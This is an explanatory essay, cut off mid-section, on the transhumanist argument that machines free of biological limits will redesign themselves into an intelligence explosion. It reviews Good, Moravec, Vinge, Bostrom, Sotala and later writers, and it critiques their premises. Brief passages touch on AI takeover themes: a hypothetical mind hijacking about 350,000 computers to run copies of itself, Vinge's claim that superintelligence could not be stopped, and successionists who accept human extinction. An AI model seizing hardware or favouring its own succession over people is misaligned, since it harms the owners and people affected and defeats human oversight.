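# The transhumanist claim that self-improving machines will escape the limits of the human body

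## What the claim says and where it came from

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957. A movement under that name took shape in the late 1980s. Transhumanists mostly hope for changes to people, such as longer lives, better memories and freedom from disease, but many also believe that self-improving machines will escape the limits of the human body.

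The claim is roughly that a human thinker has to eat and sleep, and dies when the body gives out, whereas a thinking machine would have no living body to look after. It could run faster than a brain, copy itself, and work on the design of the computers it runs on. Better computers would make it a better designer, which would lead to still better computers. So machine capability could grow quickly, far past the human level, with no limit close enough to stop it.

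The claim combines two ideas, that a machine lacks the limits of a human body and that it could improve itself. Transhumanist writers have presented them together for so long that they can look like a single idea.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. A mind is a pattern of processing, and the same pattern can run on materials other than brain tissue.
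2. Biology limits how fast, how much and how long a human being can think.
3. A machine mind escapes those limits.
4. Designing computer hardware is intellectual work, and a capable enough machine can do it.
5. Each gain in capability helps produce the next, by enough to keep the growth going.

The conclusion is that machine capability, once it reaches a certain level, will grow rapidly and without a near limit.

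Premise 1 is called substrate independence: a mind is defined by its pattern of processing, so different physical materials could run the same mind. It is usually supported by a theory called functionalism, and Max More reports in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that most transhumanists accept some form of that theory. Functionalism holds that a belief or a desire is whatever plays a certain causal role, responding to the senses, interacting with other mental states and producing behaviour. If synthetic parts played the same roles as neurons, the same mind might carry on in them. More, who helped found the movement, adds a qualification that critics tend to miss. A mind must always exist in some physical form, though not necessarily a biological one, so a machine mind still needs a machine.

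The boldest use of this premise is uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a human mind to a computer by copying the brain's working structure. Bostrom describes three steps. First, a machine scans a particular brain, perhaps by imaging thin slices of it under microscopes, in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons. Engineers then build that network from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Finally, a powerful computer runs the whole structure. If uploading worked, the person's memory and personality would exist as software, in a robot body or in a virtual world. Bostrom says transhumanists disagree about whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

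The forecast about machines requires only the weaker claim that some non-living system can do the work that minds do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument, so a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Somebody who thinks an uploaded person would be a mere imitation can still accept everything that follows.

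Some of the biological limits in premise 2, such as fatigue and death, are obvious. Others are engineering constraints. In a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) wondered why people are not cleverer. He suggested that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. A better brain would then need a larger head, but the head may be about as large as it can get without making a person top-heavy, and the body about as tall as its bones can support. A computer, by contrast, can fill a building, and Good expected future electronic components to work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

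Premise 3 assumes more than it appears to. A machine has no bones to strain, but its circuits need power and its parts wear out, so it could escape the body's limits and still acquire new ones. The premise supports the transhumanist case only if the new limits are less restrictive or easier to manage.

Premise 4 is easier to understand if we separate hardware from software. Hardware is the physical machine, including its processors, memory, power supply and cooling. Software is what runs on it, including programs and, in present AI systems, the large tables of numbers learned in training. Software is far easier to change. Hans Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, observed that a program one person writes in a few days may take months to turn into special-purpose circuitry. For this reason, he expected the first near-human machines to run on general-purpose computers,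 with conversion to more efficient hardware coming later. Premise 4 covers only the design of hardware, not its manufacture. A design is information, so a machine can produce one by thinking, but somebody or something still has to make the chip.

Premise 5 describes recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system helps make a better system, which is then better at making the next. The words "by enough" matter because every machine in a series could design a better successor while progress slowed almost to a stop, if each improvement were smaller than the last or took longer to find. If the process instead makes AI progress accelerate sharply, the result is usually called an intelligence explosion.

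Premises 2 and 3 are about the body, and premise 1 is meant to make the idea of a mind without a living body intelligible. Premises 4 and 5 are about self-improvement. Either group could be true while the other is false.

Machines could escape the limits of the body without an intelligence explosion. If machine minds are tireless, easy to copy and cheap to run, but each new generation of chips takes more effort to design than the last, the world gets an enormous workforce that never ages, and perhaps great wealth, but no runaway self-improvement. An explosion might also happen even if intelligence requires a body that senses and acts, because robots have bodies and might still design better robots. It might not even require machines. I. J. Good thought that if machine intelligence reached a limit, the main hope of explosive progress in the sciences would lie in "specially bred men and women".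 In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge likewise counted biological improvement of the human intellect among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

Chalmers gives the standard philosophical version of the argument, which leaves out the body. He has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; that will lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or deliberate prevention. He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion, a narrower scenario in which ever faster machine researchers design ever faster computers. Either could happen without the other, because running a mind faster does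 not in itself make it more intelligent.

Chalmers's version also reaches a more modest conclusion. He grants that no such process can continue forever under present physics, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. "Open-ended" growth therefore seems to require only a very high ceiling, not infinite growth. He also took "soon after" to mean within decades, where many enthusiasts would have said years or days. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, since nobody had yet found the right algorithms. Hardware redesign by machines is therefore central to only one version of the argument, and a person could accept an explosion driven almost entirely by better programs.

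### How the pieces came together

The premises about the body are older than the electronic computer. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, complained that a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in food and also need exercise. He proposed keeping the brain and discarding most of the rest of the body. The brain would sit in a short rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system to supply its blood. The eyes would look into telescopes and microscopes, and the nerves would operate machinery directly. These brains could join into compound minds that would outlive their members. Eventually, synthetic apparatus would gradually replace the brain cells without interrupting consciousness.

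That last step is an early form of substrate independence. Bernal also made the space argument, claiming that beings living in the cold emptiness between planets would find a growing advantage in "containing no organic material at all".

Bernal was cautious about his scheme for a mechanised human being, and gave it, or something like it, about an even chance. He pointed out that the mind had always evolved with a body, and that changing the body would have unpredictable effects on the mind that might wreck the whole organism. His mechanised human being also still needs upkeep. Its blood has to flow, and it has special organs for repairing the others. Bernal came close to the idea of self-improvement when he expected transformed people to take charge of the surgery that transforms others, but he never claimed that each round would speed up the next.

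Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, supplied that element. Once a machine is good enough, he wrote, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and then an "explosion" will clearly occur. His 1962 essay gave a recipe. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard; at many times the expense, build one with that of a baby; for a little more, reach the level of the baby Newton. Then educate it, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought the odds favoured there being none. An editor of the volume added a note of dissent, suggesting that in some very hard fields human scientists might keep an advantage, because they can draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine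 language. (The editor's example was psychical research, which has not helped the note's reputation. The thought behind it is a respectable one, though, and it has had a long life since.)

The famous statement came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge keeps this proviso when he quotes the passage, but many others drop it.

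Premise 4 follows directly from the definition, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. Anyone who rejects it must deny that such a machine can exist or that hardware design is purely intellectual. Premise 5 follows less directly, because a machine's ability to design something better than itself guarantees at least one further step but not a rate of improvement. "Unquestionably" is a strong word for a conclusion that depends on a rate. The argument also doesn't rely on the machine's freedom from food, sleep or death. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to resemble a brain, with "vast artificial neural circuitry", and declined to guess at the principles of the later ones, which machines would design.

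Moravec, then at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, combined the two ideas in a 1978 essay. He began with space travel, where people need "massive, Earth simulating machinery" to stay healthy, while small probes cross the Solar System unprotected. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, and the Viking programme landed machines on Mars for one billion. He argued more generally that a machine only as clever as a person would cost less to make and maintain, so the same resources would support more of them. He expected people to set multitudes of these machines to work as programmers and engineers, improving their own software and hardware, so that each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last.

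Machines can supply the workforce for self-improvement because they need little upkeep. I think any reader would at first find this the most persuasive form of the link between the claim's two halves, and the link is more economic than logical.

If machines cost more to keep than human engineers, the machines could still improve themselves, but fewer of them would be doing that work.

Moravec offered people a way to keep up, which he called transmigration. A robot surgeon replaces the brain about a hundred neurons at a time with a program that behaves identically, while the patient stays awake and checks each substitution with a button. At the end the mind runs on a computer. The patient can then turn a control to think a thousand times faster, store copies on tape in case of accidents, and travel by laser. Moravec also imagined robot factories in the asteroids that build more robots, a system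 that would grow exponentially if the machines reproduced faster than they wore out. He predicted "truly smart machines" by 2010, based on a comparison with the pace of evolution. He and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky extended the case against the biological body in essays of the 1990s.

A movement then formed around such ideas. More and Tom W. Bell started *Extropy* magazine in 1988, an email list followed in 1991, and the Extropy Institute opened in 1992. The word "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meant a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. At the Extropians' first conference, in California in 1994, Moravec gave the keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the movement. The Extropians added little to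 the argument itself, but they did add a set of values in which endless growth is good. Under their principle of "perpetual progress", they called for removing biological, political, cultural and psychological limits and for growing "without bound". Someone who holds that principle would welcome a forecast of open-ended machine growth, and so has reason to check it more carefully.

Vinge gave the forecast its dates. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and computers, and improved human biology. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his date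 mainly on its steady improvement.

Vinge argued that animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected that machines running such experiments faster still would outpace humans by a similar margin and create more intelligent successors on ever shorter time scales. He called this point the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there.

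Yet he doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality, and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. This poses a difficulty for the premises about the body, because escaping slow neurons most clearly makes a mind faster, and the difference in quality would have to come from something else.

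Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed, which advocates of a forecast do not often do. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. There would be some very powerful computers but no runaway. Evidence could therefore count against premise 4.

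### An ethical outlook and an empirical forecast

Bernal opened his book by distinguishing a "future of desire" from a "future of fate", and wrote that human reason has never learnt to separate them. The distinction applies fairly well to his successors. Transhumanism is mainly a view about what is worth wanting, while the prediction that self-improving machines will advance rapidly is true or false whatever anyone wants.

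The movement's own documents are mostly consistent with this. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, defines transhumanism as a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition, together with the study of the technologies involved. "Possibility" is an empirical claim, but a weak one. The FAQ also suggests that some posthumans may find it advantageous to discard their bodies and live as patterns of information on fast networks. More insists that no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism, and denies that transhumanists loathe the body, which he calls a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering. Someone can want better memory drugs and a longer life while expecting AI to improve slowly.

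Outsiders often describe transhumanism differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology puts machine intelligence at its centre, as a force that will eventually make flesh-and-blood humans obsolete. That description fits Moravec well but fits people mainly interested in ageing or genetics much less well, and the entry itself reports a distinction between "carbon-based" and "silicon-based" transhumanism. More and Bostrom had their own reasons to present the movement as moderate, but disagreement within it is easy to find. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* discusses a post that the futurist Anders Sandberg, a regular on the Extropians' email list, sent to that list after a workshop on the subject. Sandberg was struck by how confident some participants were about the speed of self-improvement, and he set out several factors that might limit it.

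A person can also accept the forecast and dislike it. Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen at all, it would be almost impossible to stop, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. He wrote that, despite his technological optimism, he would sometimes have been more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty.

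## The case that a body is a cost machines can avoid

The transhumanist premises about the body amount to a comparison between the cost of keeping a person and the cost of running a machine. Several writers have quantified the difference, and their figures make the case far more impressive, though some measure less than they seem to.

### Moravec's chess program and deep-sea diver

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) began with a person in a virtual-reality harness, which supplies everything the wearer sees, hears and touches and records every movement. The harness can give the wearer the body of a distant robot or a simulated body. As the original body ages, the wearer turns up the volume, later connects the electronics directly to the nerves, and finally gives up muscles and sense organs altogether, leaving a brain in a vat. When the brain begins to fail, electronic parts gradually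 replace it, until the personality is a pattern that can move between computers.

Moravec, one of the most enthusiastic advocates of leaving the body behind, accepted that human minds need at least the illusion of having one. People begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, where they float in warm salt water in silence and total darkness. An uploaded human would therefore need a constant supply of sensations, from a robot or a simulation, to stay sane.

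Moravec's example of a completely bodiless mind was a chess program. It contains no model of wooden pieces, the opponent's stare or the bright lights at a tournament, only a compact mathematical description of positions and moves. The board on the screen is there for the human player. He also wrote that the program's consciousness is "pure chess". Whether or not that is true, the economic argument depends only on the program playing well without using computation to simulate a body.

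He then imagined programs at least as clever as people at mathematics, engineering, art and business, sharing a vast computer network with uploaded humans. All of them earn their living by trade and buy memory space and computing cycles. An uploaded human does badly in this market, like someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. The human perceives other programs as animals or demons, and data as books or treasure chests. The computer has to construct these scenes, the simulated brain has to turn them back into ideas, and the human pays for both steps.

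Moravec estimated that a human brain would take less than 10¹⁵ bits to store. If a body and its surroundings took a thousand times more, the total would be about 10¹⁸ bits, enough to store roughly a thousand minds without bodies. Moravec's simulated city of a million people takes 10²⁴ bits, which would be enough for a billion such minds.

The result depends on the thousandfold figure, which Moravec assumed rather than derived. He also gave every inhabitant separate surroundings, although a million people in one city could share the streets and the weather. A bodiless engineer would still have to store much information about the physical world.

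The figure for the brain is also uncertain. Moravec explained where it came from in *The Senses Have No Future* (1997). A robot vision program needs about 100 operations to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina processes about a million points ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion operations a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a multiplier of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave him ten trillion operations a second for the brain, and he based his estimate of its storage on the same comparison. Using 1,000 or 100,000 instead would have made the result ten times smaller or larger.

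Moravec's bodiless minds must also pay for their memory and computing time. Those that don't earn enough shrink and disappear, or merge with others. Some do the equivalent of manual work, turning raw matter into more computing hardware. His argument shows how a mind could avoid the expense of a simulated body, but it doesn't show that the mind could avoid the expense of hardware.

### Minsky on wearing out and learning slowly

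Minsky (1994) wrote in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* that every cell depends on thousands of chemical processes, each of which sometimes makes a random mistake. The body has many ways of correcting these mistakes, but each handles only one type, and there are too many types to catch them all. Repairing larger damage would require something like a catalogue of which cells belong where, which the genes don't contain. Computers often keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them routinely. Minsky guessed that no animal evolved anything similar because such thorough error correction would also stop mutation, leaving the animal's descendants unable to adapt. If he was right, medicine can postpone ageing, but evolution has left no easy way to abolish it.

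Minsky's remedy was to replace the body's parts. Hearts are pumps, he wrote, and digestive systems are chemical reactors. The brain is harder to replace, because someone who swapped theirs for another would lose the knowledge and habits that made them who they were. But Minsky thought engineers could copy a brain without reproducing every detail. Living systems have evolved to tolerate variation in their smaller components, or they wouldn't work at all, so each part of the copy only has to function well enough to have the same important effects on the other parts. This is one of the better arguments for substrate independence because it gives a reason to expect that much of the brain's fine chemistry won't matter, though it assumes engineers can tell which effects are important.

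To show how slowly people learn, Minsky cites Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and nonsense syllables, and later took tests of what they remembered. Nobody learned more than about two bits a second for any extended period. At that rate, a person who spent twelve hours a day learning would learn 86,400 bits a day and about three billion in a hundred years, which would fit on a compact disc. Memorising the complete works of Shakespeare, at about 130 million bits, would take at least four years.

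The tests measure only what people can reproduce afterwards. Minsky admitted that they did not much resemble real life and that nobody had good estimates for skills such as painting or skiing, though he saw no reason they should be different. Moravec's figure for the brain is more than 300,000 times larger than three billion bits. Either most of the brain's storage has little to do with what a person learns, or the tests miss most of the learning, in which case people learn much faster than Minsky thought.

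He was bolder about speed. Events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so he thought engineers could design minds that think a million times faster than people. To such a mind, half a minute would seem like a year, and an hour like a human lifetime. The arithmetic is right, but a machine with faster parts does not necessarily think faster. If it needed a million operations, one after another, to do what a brain cell does in a single step, it would lose its millionfold advantage.

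Minsky observed that the programs of his day stopped or produced nonsense when anything went slightly wrong, whereas a person tries something else. He thought people could do this because the brain represents the same knowledge in many ways, so when one fails another can take over. Machines would need that variety as well as faster parts, and lacking a body does not provide it.

### Bostrom's ten advantages

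The fullest list of machines' advantages is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and is available online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. It has ten items, five about hardware and five about software.

Bostrom began with the speed of the basic components. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. His conclusion was more careful than Minsky's. In under a second, a brain can perform only about a hundred steps in sequence, so it has to do an enormous number of things at once. A machine could also do many things at once, and could run the long chains of quick steps that many important algorithms need.

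Signals also travel faster inside a machine. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres a second or less, while electronic processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. Bostrom asked how large a brain could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within ten milliseconds. The fastest nerve signal covers 0.6 metres in the five milliseconds available each way, which limits the brain to a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system, Bostrom gave a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is roughly 1,050 kilometres across, which implies signals moving at about 70% of the speed of light. At full light speed, the volume would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. The electronic system could be eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the biological brain because the possible volume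 grows with the cube of the signal's speed.

The fastest nerve fibres would permit a brain of 0.11 cubic metres (110 litres), many times larger than the human brain, which occupies a little over a litre. Slower fibres leave much less room, but skull size and energy supply, which Bostrom also mentions, probably limit the human brain more than signal speed does.

A machine also can't combine the full size Bostrom describes with the full speed Minsky describes. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, a delay of ten milliseconds would seem like nearly three hours. For its parts to communicate as quickly, relative to its thinking, as in Bostrom's example, the delay would have to be ten billionths of a second, which limits the mind to a sphere about one metre across. Moravec noticed the same effect when he wrote that, as thought accelerates, fixed places seem to grow farther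 apart. A very large mind therefore has to think slowly or operate as a loose association of smaller minds.

The other hardware advantages are simpler. Like Good, Bostrom noted that a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and he added that it can use distant machines connected by cable. People can hold only about four or five chunks of information in working memory, while a machine could hold far more. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a machine needs less redundancy. Brains tire after a few hours and begin to decay permanently after a few decades. Bostrom wrote that microprocessors have neither limitation, but although chips don't tire, they do fail. He also conceded that the brain still compared favourably with digital computers in total computing power, although the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates of the brain's power.

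The software advantages arise because a digital mind is a file, and have little to do with speed or size. Unlike with a brain, a researcher can change one setting and see what happens, or make as many exact copies as the hardware will run. A billion copies could pool their records every hour, so that each knew everything any of them had learned. Copies with identical goals could also work together without the quarrels that slow down human groups. Designers could add special machinery for new subjects, too. Seeing takes a huge amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated circuits for it. A mind with equally good circuits for engineering or programming might do those things as easily as people see.

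One of these advantages, the direct exchange of memories, works only between minds that store memories in the same format, and Bostrom himself did not expect the first emulated human brains to be capable of it.

### Copying, editing and Amdahl's law

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares raising a child with copying a digital mind. A human child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. In the United States, the first eighteen years alone cost about $216,000 to $252,000. A copy of a digital mind is ready at once and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson, who concluded that owners would keep making copies until the wage each could earn fell to the cost of maintaining its hardware. The copies might control great wealth as a group even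 though each one was poor.

Hardware therefore limits the number of copies, much as food limits the human population. Sotala illustrated this with a mind that hijacks about 350,000 computers, the largest estimate for a criminal network at the time. The roughly 290,000 volunteers' computers in the Folding@home project together performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 3.4 billion each. If a future personal computer is a hundred times as powerful, the hijacked network performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each mind needs 10¹³, the network can run about 12,000 copies, each occupying about thirty computers. Even this formidable workforce is finite, and it depends on somebody keeping those computers running.

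Copying also makes a mind easier to edit. A digital mind could create thousands of slightly different versions of itself, test them over a long period, and delete those that were no better. An uploaded worker could save a snapshot while fresh and motivated, and restart from it whenever fatigue set in. The tired copy would be deleted, which some workers might not want. Sotala illustrates the potential of better algorithms with a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

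But an edit can damage the mind that makes it. Sotala gives the example of an upload that relieves its grief by making itself believe that its dead friends are alive, and then no longer wants to correct the mistake. Editing a mind also requires some understanding of how it works. Improvements might come quickly if general intelligence follows from a compact theory, but each one might take hard work if it is a collection of special-purpose tricks. Apart from speed and copying, most of the advantages on Sotala's list depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and he leaves open whether they are.

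Even the speed advantage has a limit, because modern computers have gained power mainly by doing more things in parallel. Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, then n processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can run in parallel, 1,000 processors cut the parallel part to 0.095 hours but leave the other five hours unchanged. The whole job then takes 5.095 hours, which is about 19.6 times faster. Even a million processors would not quite make it 20 times faster, because the five hours would remain.

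The computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. If the part that has to run in sequence stays at five hours, 1,000 processors can use the other 95 hours to do a thousand times as much parallel work, which makes about 950 times as much work in total in the same 100 hours. Sotala thinks extra parallel power might therefore act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations before deciding. Since the brain is massively parallel, at least part of intelligence must benefit from parallel power.

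Both men can be right because they measure different things. Gustafson's point supports the idea that a machine could consider more in the time available. But the speed explosion requires each generation of researchers to finish sooner than the last, so the remaining sequential steps matter a great deal. Human organisations have a similar problem, since they can hire more people but can't make any one employee think faster.

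According to an IEET commentary on Sotala's paper, such lists matter to the wider argument because Good's ultraintelligent machine has to be better than people at designing machines. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect anything that human engineers had not already brought about. The commentary treats the advantages as reasonably persuasive but not sufficient, because they must also help in making better machines. A perfect memory for train timetables, for example, would be an advantage over humans but would not help design the next processor. The commentary also questions whether perfect co-operation is an advantage, since some self-interest may be useful to any very intelligent agent.

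### What Google DeepMind lists and what it concedes

By 2026 a major AI company's researchers were making much the same case. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider how AI might progress from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. They list six advantages of digital intelligence:

- It can take in and produce information at very high speed.
- More computing power can speed up its internal processing, through faster steps or more parallel ones.
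- Its working memory and capacity to memorise can be far larger than a person's.
- It can move from one computer to another.
- People can copy it without loss, including everything it has stored from experience.
- Many copies can share what they learn at high bandwidth.

Most of these correspond to something on Bostrom's list, but by then several described existing products. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can take in several books in seconds and have already memorised large parts of the internet. Identical systems can share averaged "gradient updates", the small numerical corrections from which they learn, which comes close to the pooling of experience that Bostrom imagined. Goal coordination is missing from the six, although Genewein and colleagues discuss collectives of closely co-operating copies elsewhere.

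They use "substrate independence" to mean the ability to move between computers, which is narrower than the philosophical thesis of that name. A program can run on another digital computer with enough power, but that does not mean the pattern of a human mind could be moved out of its brain.

All six advantages grow with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues emphasise this because human brains can't grow in the same way, so the gap should widen as computers improve. But somebody has to pay for that computing power. A bodiless mind with little hardware would have little memory, run few copies of itself and think slowly.

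Genewein and colleagues also concede that digital machines have some disadvantages. Analogue computation, which uses continuously varying physical quantities instead of digits, could in principle be more energy-efficient. Digital systems also have to convert signals between analogue and digital form whenever they interact with the physical world. A recording of what one system did may not contain enough information about cause and effect to teach another system how to act. And much of the collective intelligence of human groups comes from their members' different specialities, so it is unclear how much near-identical programs would gain by working together.

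Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, compares how much a mind can process internally with how much it can take in and put out, and calls the ratio the "embodiment factor". It is high for humans, who think a great deal and communicate slowly. Lawrence argues that because people can communicate so little, they have to build rich internal models of the world and of each other, and summarise what they know in abstractions. Machines communicate so easily that they may never need such models, or may form very different ones.

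If Lawrence is right, Minsky's two bits a second are partly an advantage, because slow learning would be one reason human thought is as deep as it is. A machine without that bottleneck would lose that benefit. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to give models at least some second-hand ability to reason with human abstractions, though they do not claim to know whether that is enough. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed that systems trained mainly on human products might be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. The group treats this "abstraction barrier" as one possible obstacle among several.

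They also point out that physical processes don't speed up when a machine thinks faster. A machine that needs the result of an experiment must still wait for the chemicals to react at their usual rate. In Amdahl's terms, experiments and construction are part of the work that more processors cannot speed up.

### Succession, merger or better biology

Writers who see the body as a burden disagree about what people should do once machines can manage without one. Moravec recommended that people accept machines as their successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, in a world where the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". By 1997 he thought people could either adopt the robots' mechanisms, and so become robots, or "retire into obscurity". In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), the essayist Gwern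 recalls that Moravec once called the displacement of humans by robots "the best thing we could hope for".

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, uploading only delays this outcome. The uploaded human cannot afford a simulated body, so they first give up the body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses. Then they buy better thinking procedures from the AIs and install them one at a time. Moravec admired the clarity of the resulting mind but said it could no longer count as human. By his economic reasoning, if every human feature costs something and earns nothing, competition will remove them all, though a few humans might find a niche making human-flavoured art.

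Minsky liked Moravec's phrase "mind children" and rejected the division into "us" and "them". He wrote that robots would inherit the earth, but that they would be our children. Hanson reuses the phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which argues that people must free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, the science writer Spinney (2026) reports a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically.

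Some people now hold the successionist view with little interest in preserving humans. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that human extinction would be acceptable, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The reporter distinguishes these "AI successionists" from transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going. Moravec does not clearly belong to either group, since he proposed that people could upload their minds but still expected machines to succeed humanity.

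The inventor Ray Kurzweil wants people to merge with AI. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he makes the familiar comparison between the brain, which runs at several hundred cycles a second, and digital technology, which runs at several billion. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles complex thought, to computers in the cloud. AI would then extend its users' minds rather than compete with them. He predicts that the non-biological part of a person's mind will at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that by 2045 people will have extended their minds many millions of times over.

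The stronger the argument about costs, the harder it is to defend merging with machines. If the added part has a thousand times the capacity of the original brain, the brain contributes about a tenth of one percent of the total, and after a millionfold expansion it contributes almost nothing. Moravec would ask why anyone would keep feeding and housing it. Kurzweil can reply that people value the continuity of their own lives and are not trying to compete in a market. That is a good reason to merge, but it depends on people being free to keep something inefficient because they like it.

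The philosopher David Pearce would rather improve human biology than replace it with machines. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he accepts nearly all the usual advantages claimed for software: it runs faster than genes change, and people can copy it without limit and edit it easily. But he thinks digital computers are not conscious and that consciousness is essential to intelligence. He therefore puts his hopes in "recursively self-improving organic robots", meaning people who rewrite their own genes and use the intelligence they gain to rewrite them better. Ordinary AI would help by simulating the changes in advance. He expects humans to live in symbiosis with AI and then transform themselves, rather than simply be replaced by it.

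Pearce's own example shows why editing a brain is harder than editing a file. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person could add another genetic change to reduce the pain, but admits that the complications would soon multiply. Because humans live so long, proper trials would take decades. He expects inherited changes to unfold over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, so he gives more weight to edits that adults make to themselves.

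Vesoulis (2026) reports in *Unnatural Selection* that some technologists, partly in response to the dangers of advanced AI, are already funding companies that aim to genetically optimise human embryos, mainly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence. This is a modest version of the biological route. By Sotala's figures for human upbringing, a child conceived this way in 2026 would start productive work between the mid-2040s and the late 2050s.

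## The case that machines redesigning their own hardware would keep accelerating

Raising human intelligence through biology means waiting decades for each generation. Computers have improved much faster, with a new generation every two years or so. In the most dramatic version of the transhumanist forecast, even this interval would shrink, because the engineers would be AIs running on the machines they design.

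### Two years, then one, then six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), who later became known for his warnings about advanced AI, was seventeen when he posted the argument to the Extropians' email list. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years. (This is a loose form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years.) He then changed "years" to "subjective years", meaning years as the researchers experience them. The two versions are equivalent for human researchers, but they differ once the researchers are programs, as capable as people, that run on the latest computers.

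The rest is arithmetic:

1. The machine researchers start at human speed and take two years to produce computers twice as fast.
2. They move onto the new computers. The next doubling also takes them two years of work, but they now get through two years of work in one calendar year.
3. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on.

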